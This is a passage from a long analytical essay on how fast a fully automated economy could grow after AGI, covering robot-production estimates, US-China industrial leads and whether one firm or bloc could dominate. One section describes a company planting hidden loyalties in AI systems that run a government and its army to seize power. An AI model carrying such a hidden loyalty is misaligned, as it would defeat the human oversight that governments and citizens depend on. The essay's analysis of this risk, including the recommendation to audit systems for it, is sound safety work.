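Davidson and Hadshar's main text gives an initial doubling time of about a year, although their appendix ends by calling it "a few years". The agreement with Binder is encouraging but is not independent confirmation, because both estimates start from American data on output and capital, and Davidson and Hadshar credit Binder with suggesting the first of their two methods.

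Davidson and Hadshar then argue that growth would accelerate. Products tend to get cheaper as industry makes more of them. Across the whole economy, costs have halved with about every three doublings of production, and they guess that robot costs would halve with every one to five doublings. They reason that if robots cost half as much to make, the robot population can grow twice as fast.

The weak point is that robots are only a small part of what has to grow. In Binder's fastest-growing economy, robot manufacturing makes up 1.4 per cent of output, compared with 19.5 per cent for construction and 17.1 per cent for machinery. Free robots and free computing together would raise his central growth rate by less than a tenth. For growth to double, the whole industrial base would have to become cheaper, including steel mills, power lines and buildings. Davidson and Hadshar call this possibility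 one big uncertainty in their calculation.

They also estimate how far the acceleration could go. Five per cent of the sunlight that reaches the Earth could power 100 trillion robots as efficient as human bodies, a billion times as many humanoid robots as people have built so far. By the time that many existed, the doubling time would have fallen to a few days with the least favourable learning curve and a few hours with the middle one. The most favourable curve gives less than a second, which is absurd because the machines would have to mine ore. Because the formula can produce such a result, it is poor evidence for the other two figures.

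Living things offer a more concrete comparison. Some bacteria double within hours, fruit flies within days and rats in about six weeks under good conditions. Davidson and Hadshar prefer the comparison with flies and rats because these animals have brains and complex behaviour. They conclude that doubling times of days or weeks are physically possible for automated industry.

In the online discussion of *The Industrial Explosion*, one reader asked why the paper treats biology as a limit on speed. Evolution has not necessarily found the fastest possible design, just as a cheetah does not show how fast a vehicle can go. That is a fair objection, but the comparison with biology could also make industry look faster than it would be. A fruit fly lives on sugar and yeast that other organisms have made, much as von Neumann's first machine used ready-made parts, whereas fully automated industry would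 have to mine and smelt its own materials.

Another reader suggested duckweed as a better example. This floating plant can double in a day or two, building itself from sunlight, air, water and dissolved minerals, but it produces only more duckweed. Binder makes the same objection to fast-growing algae, which cannot generate electricity, send energy over long distances or hold large structures together.

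Part 4 replaces the comparison with an engineering estimate. A power system cannot double faster than it can generate the energy needed to build another one. Today's solar panels take about a year to generate that much, largely because manufacturers build them to last for decades. Binder designs a system to last one year, with panels of thin plastic film that robots unroll across the ground and batteries made from iron ore. Including storage and 1,000 kilometres of power lines, the system would take about ten days to generate the energy used to make its materials. The factories that produce it also take energy and time to build, so it could double every 16 days at best.

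This estimate uses known physics and assumes decades of engineering progress, but it covers only energy. With present technology, unlimited free energy would raise Binder's maximum growth rate for the whole economy only from 1.15 to about 1.5 a year, because machine tools and steel would then limit growth. He thinks vehicles, robots and chips, with their long supply chains, may be harder to speed up than power. It may be possible for the whole economy to double in weeks, but nobody has worked out how, whereas a doubling time of one to three years follows from methods that industry already uses.

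### Disputes about whether full automation will happen

Most economists expect AI to add at most a few percentage points to growth. Daron Acemoglu, a Nobel laureate, estimated in 2024 that it would add about 1 per cent to American output over a decade. Binder objects that Acemoglu essentially assumes AI will stay at its 2023 level. Since then, AI has produced original proofs that solve long-open mathematical problems, and researchers at the leading AI companies have largely stopped writing their own code. We can learn little from estimates like Acemoglu's about an economy without human workers.

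The economists Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti have a more general reason to expect slow growth. They compare production to a chain with weak links. If a product requires many tasks that cannot easily substitute for one another, the slowest task limits output. Making machines a thousand times faster does not help much while people still do some of the tasks at human speed.

Suppose a factory needs 20 tasks that take equal amounts of work, and machines take over 19. Binder argues that the workers from those 19 tasks can all move to the last one, so production could grow 20-fold before it ran out of people. Growing that much would take more than four years at one doubling a year, and he expects AI to have automated the remaining task by then. Many of the jobs that resist automation are also irrelevant to industry, so an economy can double its steel output even if people insist on human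 babysitters.

Binder's reply works only if the displaced workers can do the task that remains. If that task requires a few thousand specialists in chip-making equipment, a million former lorry drivers will not help, and growth will stall much earlier.

*Taking AGI Literally Bananas* (2026) argues that if people are still a bottleneck, by definition AGI has not arrived. This is consistent, but it does not refute Jones and Tonetti, whose argument concerns the period before machines can do everything. That period could decide a contest between states, because a country whose industry was 95 per cent automated might outproduce its rivals many times over without having AGI by that definition.

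Some of the disagreement about growth remains even among people who assume full automation. Binder believes that economists who predict slow growth are implicitly predicting that full automation will not happen. But RAND modelled a world in which AI can completely replace human workers, and by 2045 that world's economy was only three times as large as in a world where AI merely assists them. At Binder's central rate, an economy would triple in less than a year and a half.

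Binder's method cannot determine how likely full automation is. The person who reposted *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (Moorhouse, 2026), an interview with Binder, thought the analyses show that an industrial explosion is possible but provide very little information about how likely it is. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) reviews nine counterarguments and similarly concludes that most would probably not be decisive, but that high confidence in explosive growth is unwarranted.

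### Disputes about what would follow

Chip production is the most plausible bottleneck for a fully automated economy. Every robot needs computing power, and a modern chip plant depends on some of the most complex machines ever built. In Binder's model, data centres make up only 0.5 per cent of output, so the economy could spend several times as much on chips without slowing down much. But an industry that accounts for little spending can still be hard to expand. Binder's equipment data are divided into only about 70 broad industries, so the model assumes a chip plant needs no more equipment per dollar of output than the average electronics manufacturer. The model could easily miss a shortage in one narrow part of the supply chain.

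A reader of *The Industrial Explosion* raised the related objection that energy and raw material prices would shoot up as soon as robot factories needed them in bulk. This would probably happen early on, while factories multiplied faster than mines and power stations. Part 2 of *The AI Industrial Explosion* covers this transition from today's economy, which would take several years. The von Neumann rate already accounts for expanding supplies, because its calculation includes building the mines and power stations.

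Demand might also limit growth. Binder calculates that giving everyone in the world the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output, so ordinary demand could absorb at least three doublings. After that, growth would depend on whether somebody wanted more output for other reasons. States that fear each other might want it for an arms race, which doesn't depend on consumer demand.

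Firms may also be slow to adopt the new machines. *Taking AGI Literally Bananas* supposes that potential output doubles every year while actual output closes only 3.5 per cent of the gap each year. After five years, potential output has grown 32-fold and actual output nearly threefold. From then on, actual output also nearly doubles every year, about four years behind potential output. Slow adoption delays growth more than it reduces the eventual rate, but a four-year delay would leave a party with one-sixteenth the output of a rival that adopted the machines at once.

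Regulation could have a larger effect, because a government can forbid the factories. *Explosive growth from AI automation* lists the strength of the regulatory response among the main open questions. Binder doubts that a ban would last. If one American state banned the robots, investors would build in another. If the United States gave them up while China did not, China would soon have a vastly larger industrial base. Even if both countries agreed to stop, they would have to prevent every other country from acquiring the technology. This argument is weakest in the early years, when the few countries that can make advanced chips could still refuse to sell them.

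## The build-out from today's factories, and who would start ahead

To grow at the maximum rate, an economy must consist mostly of machine works, metal plants, power stations and building sites, but today's rich economies are mostly shops, offices, hospitals and homes. Even if machines that could do every job went on sale tomorrow, output would not double within a year, because too few factories make equipment for other factories.

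### Growing from a small seed

Suppose investors put a fraction *f* of a country's yearly output into a new sector that needs no workers and reinvests everything it produces. Let *K* be the sector's capital, measured in years of the old economy's output, and *g* the von Neumann growth rate. The capital grows through the sector's own reinvestment and through the money from outside:

dK/dt = gK + f

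If the old economy stays the same size, total output has doubled once the new sector has as much capital as the old one. Call this amount *k*. The first doubling then takes

T = (1/g) × ln(1 + gk/f)

For illustration, let *g* be 0.6 and *k* be 3. If investors put in 13 per cent of output, roughly what the United States now spends on new buildings and equipment, output doubles after about four and a half years. If they put in only a thousandth of output, output doubles after about twelve and a half. Cutting the investment more than a hundredfold delays the doubling by only about eight years, because the sector soon supplies nearly all of its own capital.

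Starting with more capital can therefore make up for starting later. A country that begins with twice its rival's capital is one doubling time ahead. If output doubles every year, four times the capital is equivalent to a two-year lead.

Binder uses a more detailed model, covering 71 American industries. A hypothetical planner chooses how much to invest in each industry so that the economy grows as fast as possible, while consumption and foreign trade stay at today's levels. In the model, output of machinery and metals doubles within months, because the United States makes so little of them compared with what rapid growth would require. Electricity and other utilities grow most slowly, because they are already a large part of the economy and new power stations need a lot of equipment. Binder treats utilities as the best single measure of the economy's size, because everything else needs energy.

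| Growth of American utilities | Years, plants running as now | Years, plants running round the clock |
|---|---|---|
| Twofold | 4.3 | 2.4 |
| Fourfold | 6.2 | 3.8 |
| Eightfold | 7.7 | 4.9 |

These figures leave out construction delays. If new plants start producing half a year after builders use the materials, and the country saves half its output, the first doubling takes 4.3 years even with round-the-clock operation. The second takes another 2.3 years, because by then the mix of industries is close to the one that grows fastest.

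Dismantling existing buildings and equipment for parts would speed up the build-out by a few months at most. America's are worth about $50 trillion, but people still use most of them, and houses contain little that a power station needs. A shortage of robots would not slow the build-out, since the model has tens of millions of them within a few years and hundreds of millions by the eighth year.

Binder's planner has mature machines from the first day and makes no mistakes, so real investors would probably take longer. But a real country could import more machinery than it does now, which the model rules out, and an economy close to full automation would probably have begun to shift already.

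### How many robots the world could make

In *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, a study for the research institute Epoch AI, Denain and Rivière (2026) start from factories and parts instead. They suppose that robots become able to do most manual work and that demand for them surges at the end of 2027. They estimate how many robots a year the world could be making by the end of 2030, with people still running the factories.

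| Type of robot | Made in 2025 | Recent doubling time | Clearly achievable yearly rate, end of 2030 | Higher but plausible rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 16,000 | 6 months | 1.5–3 million | 5–10 million |
| Four-legged robots | 81,000 | 10 months | 2–5 million | 8–15 million |
| Robotic arms | 570,000 | 8 years | no estimate | no estimate |
| Wheeled robots | 33 million | 3.5 years | no estimate | no estimate |
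| Drones | 16 million | 2.7 years | 100–200 million | 300–500 million |

Most of the wheeled robots are vacuum cleaners. The growth in humanoids is a poor guide to the future, because there are very few of them and most buyers want them for research or marketing.

Denain and Rivière looked at past emergencies to judge how much a surge in demand could speed up production growth. American production of fighter planes grew by a factor of 1.25 a year before the Second World War mobilisation and by 2.8 a year during it. The factor rose from 1.32 to 1.91 for Soviet tanks, and from about 1 to 1.7 for American and European artillery shells because of the war in Ukraine. In the most comparable cases, the yearly growth factor became 1.4 to 2.2 times as large. The same change would give robotic arms, wheeled robots and drones a doubling time of 10 to 16 months, and four-legged robots one of 5 to 8 months.

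This is harder to believe for four-legged robots, because few of the wartime products were growing nearly as fast before the emergency. American tank production was an exception. It was already growing by a factor of 2.57 a year, and that factor still rose to 4.47. Building a new industry can also take longer than expanding an old one. The United States needed four years to create a synthetic rubber industry from almost nothing, even with government funding during a war.

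New factories are the first source of delay. A factory usually takes 10 to 12 months to build in China, or 6 to 9 if cost doesn't matter, and two years or more in most Western countries. A manufacturer can refit an existing car plant in 6 to 10 months. The construction needed is modest. Making ten million humanoid robots a year would require about 20 plants the size of Tesla's in Texas, with about 40,000 workers to build them and at most 120,000 to run them.

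The scarcest component is the precision reducer, a gearbox that converts a motor's fast, weak rotation into the slow, strong movement of a joint. A humanoid needs 20 to 40 reducers of several types, including six planetary reducers. The world makes about 3 million planetary reducers a year, enough for only 500,000 humanoids even if robot makers bought them all. Denain and Rivière think production could grow 10- to 30-fold under strong demand, since reducers need neither clean rooms nor the nanometre precision of chips. But their calculation assumes simple hands. Tesla's current humanoid has about 50 actuators in each hand, and if other makers copied this, each robot could need three times as many reducers.

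Denain and Rivière mostly leave out robots that build robots, which would speed up production after the first few waves, so their estimates are most useful for the early years. For those years, they roughly agree with Binder's model, in which the number of robots passes 20 million in about the fourth year. This agreement is stronger evidence than Binder's agreement with Davidson and Hadshar, because Denain and Rivière's data on gearboxes and factories are separate from the national accounts that Binder uses.

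### Which countries have the most to build with

China has by far the largest stock of factory robots and is adding to it fastest. It installed 59 per cent of the world's new industrial robots in 2025, up from 54 per cent in 2024, according to the International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*.

| Country | Industrial robots installed in 2025 | Change from 2024 |
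|---|---|---|
| China | 354,000 | +20% |
| United States | 38,500 | +12% |
| Japan | 36,200 | −19% |
| South Korea | 30,000 | −1% |
| Germany | just under 25,000 | −8% |
| India | 10,500 | +15% |

The federation's earlier release, *China Tops World Record of 2 Million Factory Robots* (2025), reports that just over 2 million robots were at work in China in 2024, twice as many as three years before. But people still do most of the work in Chinese industry. China has 166 robots per 10,000 workers, according to The Robot Report, compared with 449 in Germany and 1,220 in South Korea. The United States ranks eighth in the world by this measure, also ahead of China. China leads in total robots because its industry is so large.

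A build-out depends more on who can make the robots. *Is China Leading the Robotics Revolution?* (Grant-Chapman, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that China imported nearly three-quarters of its robots a decade ago and now makes more than half of them itself. Chinese firms also made most of the humanoids sold in 2025. They buy motors, sensors and batteries from nearby suppliers, and the materials for a robotic arm cost less than half as much in China as in the United States. Some of the Chinese figures may be too high, because firms can collect subsidies by exaggerating how many robots they buy.

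The United States is strong in robotics research and software, but it has no major company that mass-produces industrial robots. *Why The United States Needs Robots to Rebuild*, by the Washington think tank CSIS, adds that American firms buy most of their motors, reducers and sensors from Japan, Germany and, increasingly, China.

China also leads in industry more broadly. It produces nearly 30 per cent of the world's manufactured goods by value, compared with about 17 per cent for the United States. It generates more than twice as much electricity as the United States and makes over ten times as much steel. It also builds more than half of the world's merchant ships by tonnage, while American yards build well under 1 per cent. Chatham House's *China’s ‘smart authoritarianism’ has upended ideas about autocracies’ limitations* (2025) lists commercial drones, electric vehicles and clean energy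 among the fields where Chinese firms are competitive or dominant.

Advanced chips are the main exception. American companies design most of the best AI chips, and Taiwan manufactures nearly all of them with equipment from the Netherlands, Japan and the United States. China can make robot bodies in large numbers, but it would have more trouble making the computers to run them.

Binder's transition model uses American data, and nobody seems to have run it for China. China already makes so much steel and machinery that it would have less rebuilding to do, so its first doubling would probably come sooner.

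### A lead in AI against a lead in manufacturing

The case for the AI leader is that it may win before factories matter. Leopold Aschenbrenner's *The Free World Must Prevail*, from Situational Awareness, argues that superintelligence will give a decisive military advantage, "perhaps comparable only with nuclear weapons". AI much better than human engineers might also design machines that grow faster than a rival's. The leader would not need to own many factories at first, since it could sell its AI's labour to countries that do.

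Forethought thinks that leading in AI could raise the United States from about a quarter of world output to more than half. Britain's share grew eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and a similar rise would take the United States to about 70 per cent. The comparison overstates the likely American gain, because Britain started with a very small share, which is easier to multiply.

How much the AI leader gains depends partly on what AI needs to improve itself. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* distinguishes progress through better software alone, through both better software and better chip technology, and through producing more chips and everything they require as well. If better software is enough, the process most likely starts in the United States and concentrates power in the owners of chips and algorithms. If better chip technology is also needed, Taiwan, South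 Korea, Japan and the Netherlands would share the power. If the whole industrial base is needed, China and the Gulf states are more likely to be heavily involved.

The argument that the leading manufacturer would start ahead depends on a delay between advances in AI and the growth of industry. Davidson and Hadshar expect machines to take over office work before manual work, partly because there is far more data on how people do office work. A company can run millions of copies of a new AI as soon as it has trained one, but it would need years to build millions of robots. During those years, the leading manufacturer, if it were second in AI, could develop or steal similar AI and would still have its factories.

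The seed model's size rule allows a rough comparison. China's manufacturing is about 1.7 times as large as America's by value. If both industries doubled every year, the United States would have to start about nine months earlier to match China. Measured by yearly robot installations, where China's lead is ninefold, it would have to start more than three years earlier, and measured by steel output, earlier still. If both industries doubled every two years instead, these head starts would have to be twice as long.

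An AI lead of a few months would therefore not make up for China's larger base. A lead of several years might, especially if the United States could draw on the industry of Japan, South Korea and Germany. The calculation also assumes that China gets AI good enough to run its factories. Anthropic argues that the United States and its allies start in a very strong position because their companies built the tools for leading in AI, and that they mainly need to avoid helping China catch up. If they could keep factory-running AI from China altogether, its factories would still depend on human workers.

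But most of the world's workers and factories are outside the United States, so Forethought expects most manufacturing after AGI to take place abroad, even if American AI directs it. American firms might collect much of the profit, but the robots would be in countries such as Germany or India, whose governments could seize them.

The United States has one large physical advantage, its lead in space. SpaceX could give it around 99 per cent of the world's launch capacity once the company's Starship rocket is flying. A Forethought podcast episode from November 2026 considers whether this could make up for China pulling ahead on Earth. For industry, the advantage would probably matter only late in the build-out, once land for solar panels ran short.

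### Whether authoritarian states would build faster

In Forethought's January 2026 podcast *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Tom Davidson and the philosopher William MacAskill also discuss the possibility that authoritarian states have a structural advantage in an industrial explosion. Such states could then lose the race to AGI and still win the race to industrial dominance. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* mentions permissive regulation as one reason for such an advantage. A build-out needs vast numbers of mines, power lines and factories, and in a democracy, courts, unions and neighbours can delay each of them.

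A dictatorship can also hold down consumption. In Binder's model without construction delays, a country that saves at about today's American rate doubles its electricity in 3.8 years. A country that reinvests almost everything beyond today's consumption quadruples its electricity in the same time. Saving more than about 70 per cent does not speed this up, because the industries that make equipment cannot expand any faster.

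China's government is already directing money into robots. Its new five-year plan makes them central to the industrial system, according to the federation's *China Makes AI-powered Robots Core of National Strategy* (2026). Grant-Chapman and colleagues describe subsidies of more than $20 billion in late 2024 and early 2025, and a state telecoms company that bought $17 million worth of humanoids. Provinces and cities compete to attract robot makers, and the state tolerates much duplication and failure. As a result, CSIS reports, China installs over twelve times as many robots as would be expected from its wages alone, while the United States installs about two-thirds of the number expected from its wages.

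Against this, Slow Boring's *A warning sign for America about Trump’s personalist rule* points out that large, complex and rich economies tend to be democracies. The exceptions are mostly small and, apart from Singapore, depend on natural resources. The pattern is weaker than it was 25 years ago, largely because of China, and it formed when growth depended on educated people who had their own ideas.

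Autocrats may also fear the changes that growth brings. *China-AI forecasts* gives the example of Chinese state firms that keep producing and retain their workers because layoffs could cause unrest. A government this wary of layoffs might be even more reluctant to automate whole industries. The state has also punished business leaders for being too successful, most famously Jack Ma, the founder of Alibaba.

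A listener to Davidson and MacAskill's conversation argued that advanced AI might calculate as well as a market does, but that prices also reveal what people want, which a central planner cannot easily find out. This problem should matter less in a build-out that mostly produces machines for making machines, since a planner can measure how much steel a power station needs.

Democracies have also shown that they can redirect their industry in an emergency. In the wartime cases Denain and Rivière collected, growth in American fighter and tank production sped up more than growth in Soviet tank production, even though the Soviet Union was fighting an invasion. An authoritarian state's clearest advantage would therefore come before an emergency, while a democracy still had to persuade voters that one was coming.

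### Whether one company could do it alone

Davidson also considers whether a single company could come to own most of the world's industry. In Forethought's scenario, the company first gains a monopoly on the best AI by automating its own research and then buying most of the world's computing power. It might also lobby for favourable rules or sabotage its competitors. At that point the company has nearly all of the world's useful cognitive labour, but few machines.

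The rest of the world owns about $400 trillion of productive physical capital, so the company could not catch up by buying capital, even if it spent $1 trillion a year. Davidson generously assumes that the company starts with $1 trillion of capital and has nine months before a competitor has similar AI. If its capital doubled every month, the company would have $512 trillion after nine months, more than everyone else combined.

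The result depends almost entirely on the doubling time. If capital doubled every two months, the company would have about $23 trillion after nine months. If it doubled once a year, as Davidson expects soon after AGI, the company would have $1.7 trillion over the same period. At that rate, it would have to keep its monopoly for more than eight and a half years to pass $400 trillion.

For this reason Davidson bet against the scenario. He later added a note that the scenario seemed more plausible, since the company might have AI far more capable than AGI. If AI had spent some time improving its own software, it could perhaps design industry that doubles much faster. But even Binder's 16-day power system assumes decades of engineering progress, and the company's AI would have to do much of that engineering and build the results within months.

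A company may not need to match $400 trillion, though. Most American capital is in housing, offices, shops and hospitals, and if the rest of the world is similar, a company could surpass the world's heavy industry with much less. A company is also better than a country at refusing trades that would help its rivals. The United States would have to stop hundreds of competing firms from selling their technology abroad, whereas the company's management could decide not to sell.

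The company's greatest difficulty would be its own government. Davidson notes that a government would have strong national security reasons to intervene, because the company could turn its factories to making weapons. The government could bring an antitrust case, refuse building permits, cut off the electricity or, as Christiano suggested, confiscate the factories. The company could hardly hide a building programme of this size. It might lobby, fight in court and make officials too dependent on its AI to risk acting against it, but a determined government could still send the police to shut the factories down.

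That check works because people carry out orders on both sides. Employees may refuse to help their company break the law, or may tell the public what it is doing, and *Liberty by Design* argues that full automation removes this safeguard. Robots could also guard the factories. If the company supplied the AI that ran the ministries and the army, it might build in a hidden loyalty to itself, and the government would then depend on the company's machines to carry out its orders. Forethought's *How should we navigate explosive AI progress?* recommends that AI projects audit their systems for such loyalties. It also recommends that governments supervise the leading projects more closely and buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers.

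A government that took over the factories might become dangerous itself. According to the description of an interview with Davidson, *how AI-enabled coups could allow a tiny group to seize power* (2025), democracies came to dominate after the Industrial Revolution because nations needed educated and empowered citizens to use advanced technology. Binder similarly argues that governments have had to listen to the people who paid taxes and fought for the state, while rulers who live off oil can often ignore their people. Automated factories and soldiers could let any government do the same.

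Davidson does not think this is inevitable. According to the European Center for Populism Studies' *Superintelligent AI Could Be Used to Undermine Democracy or Entrench Authoritarian Power*, he believes AI could also make democratic governments more responsive if they build the institutions to control it in time. They would probably have a few years to do so. Binder thinks factories may well employ more people during the first boom, and those workers could still strike until robots replaced them.

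## When a lead in output widens

A party that automates its industry first will be far ahead for a while. Once its rivals have automated too, how its lead changes depends on how fast each side grows.

### Equal and unequal growth rates

Suppose one country starts T years before another, the follower barely grows in the meantime, and both then double their output every D years. From then on, the leader is larger by a constant factor:

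ratio = 2^(T/D)

| Doubling time | Head start of 6 months | 1 year | 2 years | 4 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 years | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.5 | 2.2 |
| 2 years | 1.2 | 1.4 | 2 | 4 |
| 1 year | 1.4 | 2 | 4 | 16 |
| 6 months | 2 | 4 | 16 | 256 |
| 3 months | 4 | 16 | 256 | 65,536 |

Binder's central estimate is close to the one-year row. The top row is roughly what his figures imply for a solar-powered economy that also consumes part of its output. To produce 99 per cent of the two countries' combined output, the leader would have to be about 6.6 doublings ahead. That takes a head start of more than six and a half years if output doubles every year. A one-year head start would be enough only if output doubled about every eight weeks.

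If two parties' outputs grow at different rates, the ratio between them keeps changing. Suppose A and B start equal, and A grows at a rate of 0.8 a year and B at 0.6. The ratio of A's output to B's then doubles every three and a half years, without limit, and reaches 99 to one after about 23 years. Faster growth can also erase a lead. If A starts with four times B's output but the rates are swapped, B catches up in about seven years.

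B could grow more slowly because it saves less, regulates more or has to use more expensive energy. Its government could raise saving and loosen regulation once it saw that B was falling behind, so a lead that depends on those two differences will last only as long as B tolerates it.

In the past, followers often grew faster than leaders. One reason is that machinery earns more where it is scarce relative to workers, which attracts investment to poorer countries. If machines can do the workers' jobs, followers lose this advantage. In a March 2026 episode of Forethought's *ForeCast*, the economist Phil Trammell discusses why poor countries could stop catching up with rich ones after full automation.

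### Growth that speeds up with size

Tom Davidson, who wrote Forethought's study of whether one country could outgrow the world, thinks that growth after AGI would be superexponential, meaning that the growth rate itself would keep rising. If a larger economy also grows faster, a country that is ahead will pull further ahead even if its rival has the same technology and saves just as much. Davidson illustrates this with the formula

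Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)

Here Y₀ is a country's starting output and *k* is a constant. The formula describes an economy whose growth rate is always *k* times its output, so an economy twice as large has twice the growth rate. Suppose *k* is 0.02, A starts with an output of 2, and B starts with an output of 1.

| Year | Output of A | Output of B | Ratio | Growth rate of A per year | Growth rate of B per year |
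|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| 10 | 3.3 | 1.25 | 2.7 | 0.07 | 0.025 |
| 20 | 10 | 1.67 | 6 | 0.20 | 0.033 |
| 24 | 50 | 1.92 | 26 | 1.0 | 0.038 |
| 24.9 | 500 | 1.99 | 251 | 10 | 0.040 |

A's lead in output looks unremarkable for twenty years and then becomes overwhelming within five. Its lead in time, however, is always 25 years, because B takes that long to reach the output of 2 with which A began. The lead in output grows because 25 years of growth adds more and more to A's output.

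The formula must fail before year 25. A's first doubling takes twelve and a half years and each later one takes half as long as the one before, so A's output would become infinite in that year. By year 24.9 it would be doubling about every 25 days, close to the 16 days that Binder considers the shortest possible doubling time for a power system alone. The outcome therefore depends on how much growth can accelerate before a physical limit stops it.

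Davidson estimates that output would eventually have to double every couple of years for one country to produce 99 per cent of it. In his example, the leader's economy is 50 per cent larger than the follower's, which puts it 14 years ahead at today's growth of 3 per cent a year. If output later doubles every two years, a 14-year lead amounts to seven doublings, or a ratio of 128 to one. The ratio reaches that level only once the leader has grown that fast for the whole 14 years, because the follower's output equals the leader's 14 years earlier, when growth may have been much slower.

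Davidson's formula also overstates the certainty that a larger economy would grow faster. He relies on a feedback loop in which output buys more labour, but Binder's model already includes that loop, and its growth rate is the same at any size. An economy with twice as many factories builds twice as many new ones, so it grows by the same percentage. For growth to speed up, technology also has to improve as the economy expands, through research or practice.

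Suppose instead that growth accelerates more gently, with a country's growth rate doubling every time its output doubles three times, in line with the historical fall in costs that Davidson and Hadshar use. A again starts twice as large as B, and its output at first doubles once a year. After nine doublings, which take a little under four years, A's output doubles about every six weeks and A is 29 times as large as B. With constant and equal growth rates, it would still be only twice as large. Even a mild acceleration can therefore widen a lead greatly, but only if output has room to grow a great deal. If A and B were the whole world, nine doublings would use roughly all the power that solar panels on the world's land could deliver.

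### Trade, and the need for more than half

The American economy is about eight times the size of the British one, or three doublings. World output has recently doubled about every 30 years, so if each country had developed in isolation along the same path, Britain would be about 90 years behind the United States. It isn't, because the countries trade with each other and use the same technology.

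Davidson accepts this objection to the simple version of his argument. He reasons that countries that trade with each other should be treated as one bloc, and that larger blocs grow faster. The United States produces about a quarter of world output, so if it stopped trading, the countries that produce the rest could form a bloc and outgrow it. A party must therefore begin with more than half of world output to outgrow everyone else.

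The United States might try to get more than half of the world economy by bargaining hard with one country at a time. Davidson doubts that this would work, because a country with a quarter of the world economy has little leverage. If it walked away from the deals, its share would shrink towards zero. The natural agreement would split the gains so that everyone's share stayed the same. Trade has not given the United States a majority of the world economy in the past hundred years.

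Just over half of world output is enough in principle, but a bloc with a narrow majority would take a very long time to become dominant. Suppose a bloc with 51 per cent of world output stopped trading with the other 49 per cent, and both sides followed Davidson's formula. The larger bloc's output would have to grow nearly 25-fold to be twice the other's, and about 2,400-fold to be 99 times the other's. A bloc that started with two-thirds of world output would reach that 99-to-one lead after growing only about 98-fold. If the world can support an economy about 330 times as large as today's, as Binder's figures for solar power imply, the bloc that started with 51 per cent would lead by about 27 to one when the land for solar power ran out.

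A coalition's share of world output is also a poor measure of how fast it could expand industry, because output includes haircuts, rents and hospital care. Given China's lead in manufacturing, a coalition that excluded it might have half of world output but well under half of the world's machinery factories, metal plants and power stations.

### No country makes everything it needs

The next objection is that output consists of many different goods. Growth requires roads, robots, solar panels and the machines that print circuits on chips, and no country makes them all. Davidson gives the example of ASML, a Dutch company whose chip-making machines the United States would have to learn to build for itself. The United States would face the same problem as the lunar factory, which could not grow without parts from Earth.

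Davidson replies that a leader might accept the damage. Suppose it has more than half of world output and ends all trade, and output everywhere falls to a third of its previous level. The leader still has more than half and can still outgrow the rest. It would recover in about 19 months if its output doubled every year, and in less than two weeks if it doubled every week. Because the leader could recover from ending trade, it might not have to end it. It could demand a trade agreement that let it keep pulling ahead, or reduce its dependence on trade gradually, so that its growth slowed but its output never fell. Davidson considers the gradual course especially plausible.

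The reply depends on the assumption that a break in trade would hurt both sides equally. A country that led in software but bought its gearboxes, ores and chips abroad might well suffer more than its suppliers. Suppose the leader has 60 per cent of world output. If its output fell to a third of its former level and the rest of the world's fell only to half, the two sides would be equal. If output then doubled only every three and a half years, the leader would take about five and a half years to regain what it had lost. Few governments would survive a depression that long, whatever they promised would follow it.

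### Whether a winning bloc would stay together

No country has a majority today, but Davidson notes that the United States and its allies together do. He puts the United States at about 25 per cent, the European Union at 15, Japan at 4, Britain at 3, Canada at 2 and Australia at 1.5. These add up to 50.5 per cent, though the list leaves out some allies, such as South Korea.

A bloc that outgrew everyone else would set a dangerous precedent for its own members. Davidson imagines 100 people who each control an equal part of the economy. Fifty-one of them form a bloc and outgrow the other 49, who become irrelevant. Then 26 of the 51 could do the same to the remaining 25, and so on. People who foresaw this might prefer a rule against anyone outgrowing the others.

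Davidson suggests several reasons this worry might not stop them. The members might take the risk, as people who stage coups do. A common ideology such as democracy might hold them together, and he doubts that any smaller group would later find an equally strong reason to exclude the others. They might also use AI to make binding promises never to split. Or the leader might be a single country whose government can prevent part of its economy from breaking away. He finds the arguments from ideology and government power the most convincing.

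On his own figures, the allies would seem to have good reason to worry. The United States accounts for 49.5 per cent of the bloc's output, so once the rest of the world no longer mattered, it would need to gain only slightly on its partners to be able to outgrow them too. On the same figures, the allies would have a strong bargaining position at the start, because the bloc would drop to 49 per cent of world output if Australia alone left. Each ally could therefore demand guarantees before joining, such as a share of the factories on its own territory.

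### Britain's rise as a guide

A country that produced most of the world's output by itself would need no allies. Davidson estimates that the United States could reach about 70 per cent of world output, based on Britain's eightfold rise. The ratio of American output to that of the rest of the world is now one to three, and an eightfold increase would make it eight to three. The same calculation gives China a share of two-thirds.

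Britain's eightfold rise, from 1 to 8 per cent of world output, took place between 1500 and 1900, much of it before there were any factories. The economic historian Angus Maddison estimated that Britain had about 1 per cent of world output in 1500, 3 per cent in 1700, 5 per cent in 1820 and 9 per cent in 1870. Its share therefore grew about threefold between 1700 and 1870, a period that includes the whole Industrial Revolution. If we replace Davidson's eight with three, the American ratio becomes three to three, which would give the United States exactly half of world output. China would get about 43 per cent.

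Britain's growth was not especially fast either. Broadberry's *British Economic Growth and Development* puts growth in output per person at 0.48 per cent a year from 1700 to 1870, enough to slightly more than double it. Population growth contributed more to the rise in total output than this did. In Broadberry's view, Britain stood out because its economy so rarely shrank. Other countries were copying its methods by the late nineteenth century, and by the early twentieth the United States had overtaken it in income per person.

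The history of a group of countries fits Davidson's argument better. The Geography of Transport Systems' *Share of the World's GDP, 1CE* estimates that by 1900 the United States, Britain, Germany, France, Italy and Japan together produced about 45 per cent of world output. China and India together had fallen below 20 per cent, and by the 1970s they produced less than 9 per cent. So industrial countries that traded with each other left much of the world behind for about a century. The gap then narrowed as China and later India industrialised within the same trading system.

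The head-start arithmetic gives a better estimate of how long the United States would take to reach half of world output. Its output would have to triple while the rest of the world's stayed constant. A fully automated US economy that doubled every year would do this in about 19 months. If the economy started from today's mix of industries, Binder's model of the transition implies a little over three years, even if plants ran round the clock and there were no construction delays. Other countries would also have to hold off on their own build-out during this time, although American companies could earn a great deal by helping them start.

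Davidson concludes that the argument is strong for a bloc and plausible for a single country. He says it fails if technology spreads too easily, and he takes this objection most seriously.

### Claiming resources in space

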